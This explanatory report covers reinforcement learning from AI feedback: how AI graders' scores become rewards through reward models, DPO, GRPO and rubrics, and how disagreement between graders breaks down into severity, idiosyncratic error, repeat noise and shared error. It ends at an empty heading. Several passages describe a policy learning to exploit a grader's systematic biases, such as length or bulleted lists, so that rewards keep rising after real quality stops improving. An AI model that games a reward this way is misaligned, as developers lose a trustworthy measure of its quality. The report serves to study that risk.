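# AI graders in reinforcement learning from AI feedback: how disagreement over single responses becomes reward noise

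## How an AI grader's judgement becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model by having a second language model judge its answers, then making the favourably judged answers more likely. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT, in which people judge the answers. Many papers call the second model an "LLM judge"; this report calls it an "AI grader".

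### Policies, rewards and preference labels

After its first round of training, a language model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows a large model at this stage completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on new varieties of plants. To turn such a model into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning.

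In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. A reward r(x, y) is a number that represents how good y is as a response to x, and training shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses with high rewards. A simple checker can produce the reward for a sum by comparing the answer with the correct one, or for a computer program by running tests, but most of what people ask a language model has no such checker.

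A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt is better. RLHF relies on these comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives a real example. A user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that the position might have changed, and the user preferred the second reply.

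### From human labellers to AI graders

RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, which are expensive. The idea of having a model supply them goes back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Besides reducing cost, the researchers wanted to be able to change a training objective without collecting new human labels each time, and to find ways of supervising systems that might become more capable than their supervisors.

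The grader in the first RLAIF system received a conversation, two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response. The researchers used the probabilities it assigned to "(A)" and "(B)" as the label. These soft labels, such as 0.7 and 0.3, worked much better than labels of 1 and 0. When the grader reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and the researchers got better behaviour by limiting them to between 40 and 60 per cent to counter this overconfidence. The system used 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

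A year later, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI labels with human labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one policy on each and asked people to judge the results. On summarisation, the judges preferred the RLAIF policy to a model that had only been fine-tuned 71% of the time, and the RLHF policy 73% of the time. When they compared the two policies with each other, they preferred each about equally often. Both policies had learned to write longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered the rates against the fine-tuned model to 59% and 61%, but AI and human feedback still performed about equally well.

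The price difference was large. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.06 for an AI label and $0.67 for a human one, at 2023 prices. The lower figure even paid for two readings of every pair, once in each order, because graders tend to favour a response for its position. (The estimate left out the cost of training annotators and of setting up the AI labelling.)

By 2025 and 2026, graders were doing much more than choosing between pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning against automatic checkers had worked in mathematics and code, and researchers wanted something similar for open-ended work such as medical advice and scientific explanation. For this, the grader usually checks a response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often weighted. Rubrics are also useful where a checker exists because, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out, a right-or-wrong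 reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind the answer.

Developers can use a grader's output to train a policy in three ways. They can train a reward model on it, train the policy directly on it as preference labels, or use it as the reward itself.

### Labels that train a reward model

A reward model is a separate network that learns to give any response a number. Developers usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with one that outputs a single score. The grader compares pairs of responses, and the reward model learns scores that fit those comparisons. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

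P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The left side is the probability that response y₁ beats response y₂ on prompt x. The terms r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂) on the right are the two responses' scores, and the sigmoid function σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between scores.

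Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. Without a constraint, the policy tends to drift towards strange text that the reward model scores highly, so developers subtract a penalty. The algorithm then maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model at the start. The number τ sets the strength of the penalty.

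The grader labels a fixed collection of responses, often written by the starting policy, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the responses the policy produces later in training. Lee and colleagues call this problem staleness. They also noticed that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences was a poor guide to its usefulness. On summarisation, the reward model trained on AI labels matched held-out human choices 74.2% of the time, against 79.3% for the one trained on human labels, yet the resulting policies were equally good.

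### Labels that train the policy directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, does away with the reward model. The trick is algebraic. For the penalised objective just described, the best possible policy π* has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / τ ) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the reference model, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = τ log( π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + τ log Z(x). A response's reward is thus, up to a constant, the extent to which the best policy has raised its probability above the reference. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it vanishes when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two of them. What remains contains only the two models' probabilities, and the policy can learn from each labelled pair by minimising

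−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

where y⁺ is the response that the grader chose, y⁻ is the one it rejected, and β is τ under another name. In effect, each label widens the gap between the two responses in the grader's chosen direction. At the start of training, when policy and reference are identical, every pair with a firm label pulls equally hard. A wrong label pulls exactly as hard as a right one, the other way.

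Liu and colleagues note that DPO is much simpler to run than the two-stage method but relies on the same assumption that a single hidden score per response explains all the comparisons.

### Scores that serve as the reward

The most direct method uses no labels. During training, the policy writes a response, the grader scores it, and the score is the reward. Lee and colleagues tested this method as direct-RLAIF. They asked the grader for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the grader gave each one. A grader that gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% would therefore yield 7.4. They then rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. On summarisation, people preferred this policy 60% of the time to one trained through a reward model, with the same small grader used for both. Lee and colleagues suspected that direct-RLAIF did better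 because it avoided losing information when distilling the grader into a reward model, and because the grader scored the policy's current responses and so could not become outdated as the policy changed.

Rubrics refine the score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper that went on to appear at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, had language models write a separate rubric for each of some 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, working from reference answers. A grader checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response satisfies:

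r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

The weight of criterion j is wⱼ, and cⱼ(x, y) is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if not. In the experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfall criteria, which a response meets by avoiding some mistake, 0.9.

One of the medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. A response that meets everything except the optional criterion gets a reward of 5.0 / 5.3, or 0.94. If a second grader disagrees only on whether the response states a clear dose, which is one of the essential criteria, the reward drops to 4.0 / 5.3, or 0.75, a difference of almost a fifth of the scale.

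Gunjal and colleagues also tested a looser variant, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall. It beat training on ratings given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and scored HealthBench, so part of the 31% gain may reflect what that model scores highly. Reference answers also matter. In a follow-up on held-out HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 23.9% when trained on plain ratings, 31.7% when the grader saw the reference answer but no rubric, and 35.9% when the ratings were guided by a rubric.

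Usage has since settled somewhat. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setup for open-ended tasks, in which the grader assesses one criterion per call and writes a short critique followed by "true" or "false". The verdicts then go into a formula almost identical to the one above.

### What the policy update does with a score

A raw score of 7 out of 10 means little to a training algorithm until it knows what else the policy could have written. The usual answer since 2024 is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. Older methods trained a second large network to predict how much reward to expect on each prompt. GRPO has the policy write several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. There were 64 responses per prompt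 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the rubric experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. Each response then receives a group-relative advantage:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, G is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write each word of that response, and a negative one makes it less likely. An advantage of zero has no direct effect on the response's probability. The arithmetic is the same whether the rewards come from a reward model or straight from a grader.

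If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Coarse verdicts make such ties more common. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced tied pairs in all eight of their settings, and the policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons.

### Two graders, one prompt

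Now let two graders score the same four responses to one prompt.

| Response | Grader A's score | Advantage under A | Grader B's score | Advantage under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | +1.41 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 8 | +1.41 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | −1.41 |
| 4 | 6 | −1.41 | 7 | 0 |

Both graders give the model an average score of 7, with a standard deviation of 0.71, but their scores for individual responses have zero correlation. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by four. Dividing by three gives advantages of ±1.22, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention.) Under A, training reinforces response 1 and suppresses response 4, while under B it reinforces response 2 and suppresses response 3.

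The disagreement would also appear in preference labels. The four responses form six pairs. A and B choose the same winner in two pairs and opposite winners in two, and in each of the other two, one grader picks a winner and the other sees a tie. A reward model fitted to A's labels would learn different scores from one fitted to B's. DPO would raise the probability of response 1 relative to response 2 with one grader's labels and lower it with the other's.

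A and B agree only on the average score, which GRPO subtracts. A ranking of whole models is based on averages, while training uses the differences between single responses that the ranking discards. Good agreement about models is therefore weak evidence that two graders would train the same policy. Real graders disagree about single responses often enough for this to matter.

The table doesn't show which grader is right, or whether either is. How their disagreement affects the policy depends on its cause. If A gave response 1 the extra point by chance, the next prompt may bring an error in the other direction, and over thousands of prompts the errors could largely cancel, though learning would be slower. If A gave the point because response 1 was longer, the same error will recur across prompts, and the policy can learn to exploit it, with rewards still rising after real quality has stopped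 improving. The open questions are how much of the disagreement between AI graders is random and how much is systematic, and whether developers' efforts to reduce disagreement also reduce the systematic errors.

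## What disagreement between graders consists of

To tell random error from systematic error, it helps to break a score into parts. When grader g scores response y to prompt x, the score is a sum of six terms:

S = q(x, y) + b(x, y) + s_g + v_g(x) + u_g(x, y) + ε

- q(x, y) is the intended quality, meaning whatever the developer wants to reward.
- b(x, y) is shared error, which graders make together.
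- s_g is severity, the grader's constant tendency to score higher or lower than other graders.
- v_g(x) is the grader's view of the prompt, a tendency to score every response to that prompt higher or lower than usual.
- u_g(x, y) is idiosyncratic error, a stable mistake about this response that other graders don't make.
- ε is repeat noise, which changes each time the same grader scores the same input.

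### An example of each part

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a case of shared error. Leading models graded a pitch deck for a company selling after-school tutoring in China. They gave it more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and confident revenue projections, but none mentioned that China had banned this kind of for-profit tutoring in 2021.

Graders can differ greatly in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, although the two tracked the human scores about equally well.

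In the same study, which of two AI graders was harsher also depended on the prompt. On one English essay prompt, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were lower than the human raters' by 39% of the scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were lower by 32%. On another prompt, Maverick's were lower by 8% and Haiku's by 25%.

Song and colleagues illustrate idiosyncratic error with the scores three models gave a technical patent disclosure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 10 out of 10 for its credible detail, while Claude gave it 6.4 and GPT gave it 3.2 because it misused a cryptographic concept. But a grader that disagrees with all the others isn't always wrong. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested five graders on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. One grader flagged invented facts where the other four flagged none, and no expert has checked which was right.

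Repeat noise is the easiest part to observe. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on the same 82 rubric questions, and its two verdicts matched on 71.

### Measuring the parts

Generalizability theory provides the method for measuring these parts. Lee Cronbach, N. Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser introduced it in 1963 for tests and human raters. Earlier test theory could estimate only one source of error at a time. In the newer theory's simplest design, every rater scores every piece of work, preferably more than once. An analysis of variance then divides the spread of scores among the work, the raters and the combinations of the two.

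*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies the theory to AI graders and adds the wording of the grading instructions as another source of variation. A model with reworded instructions can behave like a different grader. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the models' ranking by severity barely changed in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

Sunkavalli's 12 models scored every Brazilian essay three times, which is enough to separate most of the parts:

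| Part of the score | Share of variance in the essay scores | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and shared error together | 60.2% | For shared error, only an outside standard |
| Severity | 16.7% | Subtracting the group mean |
| View of the prompt | 1.0% | Subtracting the group mean |
| Idiosyncratic error | 14.3% | Adding graders |
| Repeat noise | 7.8% | Regrading, or adding graders |

Quality and shared error are in one row because both are the same for every grader, so no analysis of the graders' scores alone can separate them.

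These shares would differ in training, because essays by hundreds of students probably vary more in quality than 16 responses from one policy to one prompt. Errors would therefore make up a larger part of the spread within a training group. The shares also depend on how the scores are used. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score on a safety benchmark. Repeat noise was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% of that uncertainty, because it had averaged out. It doesn't average out in training, which uses the scores of single responses.

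### What removes each part

If one grader scores a whole group, s_g and v_g(x) are the same for every response and disappear when GRPO subtracts the group mean:

Sᵢ − S̄ = (qᵢ − q̄) + (bᵢ − b̄) + (uᵢ − ū) + (εᵢ − ε̄)

Here i marks a response and a bar marks the group mean. The same two terms cancel in preference labels, because these compare two responses to one prompt. In Sunkavalli's essay data, those two terms make up about 45% of the variance that graders add. Of the rest, 65% is idiosyncratic error and 35% is repeat noise.

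The cancellation fails if different graders score different members of the group. It also fails when the grader must give a pass or a fail, as many rubric graders do. A severe grader then sets a higher bar than a lenient one, and the two disagree on responses that fall between their bars. Sunkavalli found that, with a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on their human scores but failed when graded by Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced this figure to 10%.

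Regrading reduces only repeat noise. As Sunkavalli notes, it makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias. Scoring each response five times and averaging the scores divides the variance of ε by five, which in the essay data would remove 28% of the error that remains after subtracting the group mean. Even unlimited regrading would remove only 35%.

Setting the grader's sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero makes scores repeatable with less compute. But as Messing points out, a model at temperature zero picks its most probable output even when another is almost as probable. A grader that would wrongly accept a response in 55% of runs may now accept it every time, so an error that was partly repeat noise becomes entirely idiosyncratic.

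Adding graders reduces idiosyncratic error as well, because one grader's mistakes partly offset another's. In Kishore's simulated data, the reliability of a response's score was 0.74 with one grading, 0.78 with five gradings by the same model, and 0.87 with one grading by each of three models. None of these steps reduces b(x, y), because if every grader overrates the pitch deck, the average overrates it too.

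### How one grader's scatter becomes a bias

Calculations about reward noise often treat a grader's errors as independent random draws, which is reasonable for repeat noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, assumes independent, normally distributed errors to derive the chance that GRPO gives a response an advantage of the right sign.

Across many graders, idiosyncratic error u_g(x, y) looks like random scatter around a response's true quality. But if one grader supplies all the rewards, each response gets only one draw from that scatter, and regrading the response gives the same error again. Averaged over regradings, the reward is q + b + u_g, plus the terms that cancel, and the training algorithm cannot distinguish u_g from quality.

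In generalizability theory, this is the difference between a random and a fixed facet, where a facet is a source of variation such as the grader. Graders are a random facet if the results should hold for other graders of the same kind, and a fixed facet if the results need only describe the graders in use. When graders are fixed, their differences over single responses count as part of what the scores measure instead of as error. When Kishore treated three simulated graders as fixed instead of random, the reliability of their average rose from 0.93 to 0.98 without any change in the scores.

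A developer who checks only whether a grader gives the same score twice will therefore overestimate how reliable its scores are. Sunkavalli's variance shares imply that, within a prompt, two scores for an essay would correlate at about 0.90 if they came from the same model and about 0.72 if they came from different models.

*Thomson* (2026) shows how the same problem can enter a training pipeline. It estimates a signal-to-noise ratio by taking the spread of scores within a group and subtracting the variation between regradings. This ratio would be zero only for a grader that scores at random. A grader that ignored quality and reliably rewarded length would get a high ratio, contrary to the paper's claim that a grader whose scores had nothing to do with quality would get zero.

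How much of the scatter is stable depends on the grader. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation of scores was two to four times as large between three graders as between ten runs of one grader, though that comparison includes severity, which GRPO would remove. By contrast, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade responses to 29 questions 50 times and found that repeat noise made up 44.7% of the variance. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares seven models' scores for the same texts without regrading, so its residual combines noise with each model's stable reading of a text. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per item to separate the two.

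However, a policy rarely writes the same long response twice, and each new response brings a new value of u_g, even if regrading the same response would not. If these errors have a standard deviation of one point and are unrelated to any feature that recurs across responses, their average over 10,000 responses will typically be about 0.01 points from zero. But if the grader also adds 0.2 points to any response with a bulleted list, the average bonus for lists stays at 0.2 however many the policy writes.

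A stable error biases the policy only if it correlates with some feature that the policy can learn to produce. Otherwise it acts as reward noise, even though regrading would never reveal it. Training that passes several times over the same labelled responses, as DPO can, is more exposed to these errors because each pass repeats them.

The 14.3% share for idiosyncratic error in the essay data includes both kinds, and a regression on likely features is one way to separate them. Kishore built a preference for length into the simulated graders, worth 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of length. The graders' scores were highly repeatable, and their average correlated at 0.88 with human scores. The preference appeared only when Kishore regressed the gap between AI and human scores on length. All the graders had the same preference, but a similar regression on the gap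 between one grader's scores and the others' could find a preference peculiar to that grader.

Variance that a rubric leaves unexplained may be systematic rather than random. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models score pairs of responses on five criteria and give an overall verdict. The criterion scores left about 55% of the variance in the verdicts unexplained. Random variation between repeated gradings could produce that result, or a consistent preference for something outside the rubric could.

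### What the usual measures of agreement detect

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. In the safety benchmark that Messing studied, 94% of responses were safe. Two graders that each called a random 94% of responses safe would agree 89% of the time.

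Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. Suppose two graders each accept 57% of responses. By chance they would agree 51% of the time. If they actually agree 76% of the time, kappa is 0.25 / 0.49, or 0.51, so they have covered about half the distance from chance to perfect agreement. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement between a training grader and human annotators on 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76.

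Kappa also falls when graders differ in severity. If one accepts 80% of responses and the other 50%, they can agree on at most 70%, and kappa can't exceed 0.4 even if they would rank the responses in the same order.

For numerical scores, Pearson correlation is the covariance of two graders' scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It does not detect whether one grader is consistently harsher than the other. If grader A gives four responses 6, 7, 8 and 9, and grader B gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1.

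The intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) penalises the three-point gap. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the model behind it, in which a score is an overall mean plus an effect for the response, an effect for the grader and a residual. The coefficient is

ICC(2,1) = V_response / (V_response + V_grader + V_residual)

where each V is a variance. For the two graders above it is only 0.27. A second version, the consistency ICC, leaves out V_grader and would be 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, since a higher consistency value reveals systematic bias between raters.

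Song and colleagues found an average Pearson correlation of 0.72 between graders and an average ICC(2,1) of 0.67, and attributed the difference to such biases. The comparison is rough, because they calculated the correlation from scores on single criteria and the ICC from whole responses.

| Measure | Severity | View of the prompt | Idiosyncratic error | Repeat noise | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
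| Percentage agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pearson correlation | No | Yes, across prompts | Yes | Yes | No |
| ICC(2,1) between graders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any of these between runs of one grader | No | No | No | Yes | No |

For GRPO with numerical scores, the most informative statistic is a Pearson correlation or consistency ICC calculated within each prompt, because it excludes the same terms that training excludes. The same statistic can measure different kinds of agreement. For example, the ICC(2,1) values of 0.58 and 0.77 in *The Coin Flip Judge?* compare runs of a single grader, so they don't measure disagreement between graders.

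### Does disagreement measure error?

According to *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), "Low inter-judge agreement signals high reward noise". The decomposition shows why this is only partly right. When two graders score the same response, the difference between them is

S_A − S_B = (s_A − s_B) + (v_A − v_B) + (u_A − u_B) + (ε_A − ε_B)

The formula includes differences in graders' severity and in their views of the prompt, which may do no harm in training, but it leaves out the errors graders share, which may do the most harm.

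If there is one correct score, disagreement between graders sets a minimum on their error. Scores of 6 and 8 have a mean squared error of at least 1, which occurs when the correct score is 7. If the correct score is 10, the mean squared error rises to 10, although the graders still disagree by only two points.

Disagreement can rise as graders improve. Song and colleagues repeated their test, but had each grader recall relevant knowledge and write its own rubric before scoring. Claude and GPT now both criticized the tutoring pitch's legal problem. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9. The average correlation between graders fell from 0.64 to 0.43 on one model's responses and from 0.67 to 0.53 on another's.

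The researchers concluded that much of the original agreement had been superficial. The pitch supports that conclusion, but the averages are harder to interpret because graders with different rubrics are partly measuring different things. In a related test, giving the graders five common headings with no shared content beneath them more than doubled their agreement. The study also had no human scores to show which set of grades was more accurate.

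### Does agreement show accuracy?

Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI graders with human labels on seven collections of essays, dialogues and answers that people had rated on ordered scales. On all seven, the AI graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels. For one collection of assistant replies, the average kappa, weighted to count larger differences in rating more heavily, was 0.66 between graders and 0.31 between graders and human labels.

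They also examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. Three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar pattern among nine graders, who were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

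Some of the errors in Rao and Callison-Burch's study may come from the human ratings or the rubrics rather than the graders' judgement. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where those people disagreed. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the graders' rubrics left out. On a set of learner essays, people used the top two levels for 36.3% of ratings, while Jev and the three language models each used them for at most 4.2%. If the developer wanted scores that followed the human convention, this is still shared error, but a better rubric might correct it.

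### When no single score is correct

The decomposition assumes that a response has one true quality, which is doubtful for many tasks. Song and colleagues give the example of whether a Gothic horror story should aim for "atmospheric dread" or "psychological ambiguity", a question without a correct answer. They also cite Plank (2022), who argued that disagreement between human annotators carries information about how difficult or ambiguous an item is, so it is not only noise.

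Some disagreement reflects hidden context, meaning something that affects a preference but isn't recorded in the label. A beginner and an expert may rightly prefer different explanations of the same thing. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) report that Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) argued that pooling such preferences favours the majority and ignores minorities.

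This objection changes what "error" means. Where several scores are defensible, q(x, y) can only be quality by the developer's chosen standard, and u_g(x, y) may be a matter of taste. The effect on training is the same, because a policy that learns from one grader will learn that grader's taste whether or not it is legitimate.

It also makes graders harder to evaluate. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (November 2026), He, Shan and colleagues re-examined three software-engineering benchmarks on which several people had rated each item. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance but allows any number of raters. In one task, people rated how well commit messages (notes explaining a change to code) gave the reason for the change. On the half of the messages that divided people most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while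 people's agreement with one another was only 0.40, so GPT-4 appeared to be the better judge.

But a median of six ratings varies less than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

Selecting contested items also creates an illusion, because an item qualifies only if people's ratings conflict. On contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to have a large lead over the human raters. When the researchers put a human rater in the AI's place and selected contested items using only the other raters' disagreement, that human appeared to have a lead of similar size.

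Dsouza and Kovatchev had two people rate each of 720 pairs of responses twice, once by scoring each response and once by choosing the better one. The two formats mostly produced disagreement on different items, with a correlation of only 0.2. With two people per item, chance alone would weaken that correlation, but the result still suggests that some disagreement comes from how the question is asked, which is a reason not to treat ambiguity as a fixed property of a response.

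Legitimate differences of opinion can't explain all the disagreement between graders, either. On the code summaries where all three people gave the same rating for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with them was only 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python.

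## How often graders disagree about single responses

The simplest disagreement to measure is repeat noise, the disagreement of one grader with itself.

### One grader, the same input

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models three times each with identical inputs and settings. One task was to decide whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. Krippendorff's alpha across each model's three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

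The same three models had lower alphas, of 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations in which the grader names the better of two chatbots or declares a tie. Even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so two of Qwen's runs disagreed on average on at least about a quarter of the conversations.

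When Haldar and Hockenmaier made the graders repeatable by switching off random sampling on the summary task, each model's accuracy against human labels stayed about the same as in a single sampled run. A majority vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

The noise behind these averages varies widely between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the grader's most common verdict on that question. For the median question the rate was only 4% or 6%, depending on the grader, but for 28% of questions it was above 20%, and for one it reached 56%. (A rate above 50% is possible because the grader could also declare a tie.) Two runs differ from each other more often than a single run differs from the most common verdict.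 If 14% of runs go against the majority on a question with two possible verdicts, two runs chosen at random will disagree 24% of the time.

The experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the flips reflect position bias as well as random variation between runs. The answers were also hard to tell apart, since the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the average flip rate to 2.8% for one grader and 7.9% for the other.

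Flip rates were lower on a task with a clearer criterion. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) studied graders that judge whether an AI agent completed a computer task, using 1,019 human-labelled recordings of agents at work. Grading the same recordings again at a temperature of 0.7 flipped 6–9% of verdicts, although overall accuracy was stable. Small changes to the input, such as showing different screenshots or removing the red click marker, flipped another 5–7% and changed accuracy by less than half a point.

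Accuracy can stay the same while verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 40 of 1,000 verdicts go from right to wrong and 40 others go from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged, but 80 responses receive a different reward.

### Answers of similar quality

The answers in a GRPO group tend to be close in quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how much this matters. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair twice, once in each order. In the easy version, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A pair counted as inconsistent if swapping the answers did not exactly reverse the verdict.

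| Grader | Inconsistent pairs, answers from six models | Inconsistent pairs, answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

All 13 models became less consistent on the hard version. When Feng and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers with a Qwen model's, one grader's rate barely changed (38.8% against 38.6%), so Gemini's writing style doesn't seem to be the reason.

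The measure combines position bias with repeat noise, and it counts a change from a tie to a preference as a full inconsistency. The human figures aren't directly comparable with the model figures because different people judged the two orders of each pair, so they reflect disagreement between people rather than a single judge's inconsistency.

Feng and colleagues also counted how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to fit a single ranking of the six answers. On the hard version, the average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. If a correct ranking exists, the graders made at least that many errors per question on average, so GPT-5-Chat got at least 22% of its verdicts wrong. Nearly all the contradictions came from swapping the order of the two answers being compared. GPT-5-Chat had 6.5 inconsistent pairs per question, each of which needs at least one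 change, leaving only 0.2 changes for other contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Some of the inconsistency seems to come from criteria that shift from pair to pair. When a grader wrote one rubric for each question and used it for all 15 pairs, inconsistency fell by 16%.

A grader's preferences also depend on whether it scores responses or compares them directly. On the easy version, GPT-5-Chat's scores and direct comparisons implied the same preference for 78% of pairs. On the hard version, this fell to 42%, probably in part because scores produce more ties when answers are close. A developer may therefore train on quite different preferences depending on whether they use a grader's scores or its preference labels.

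### The same content in different words

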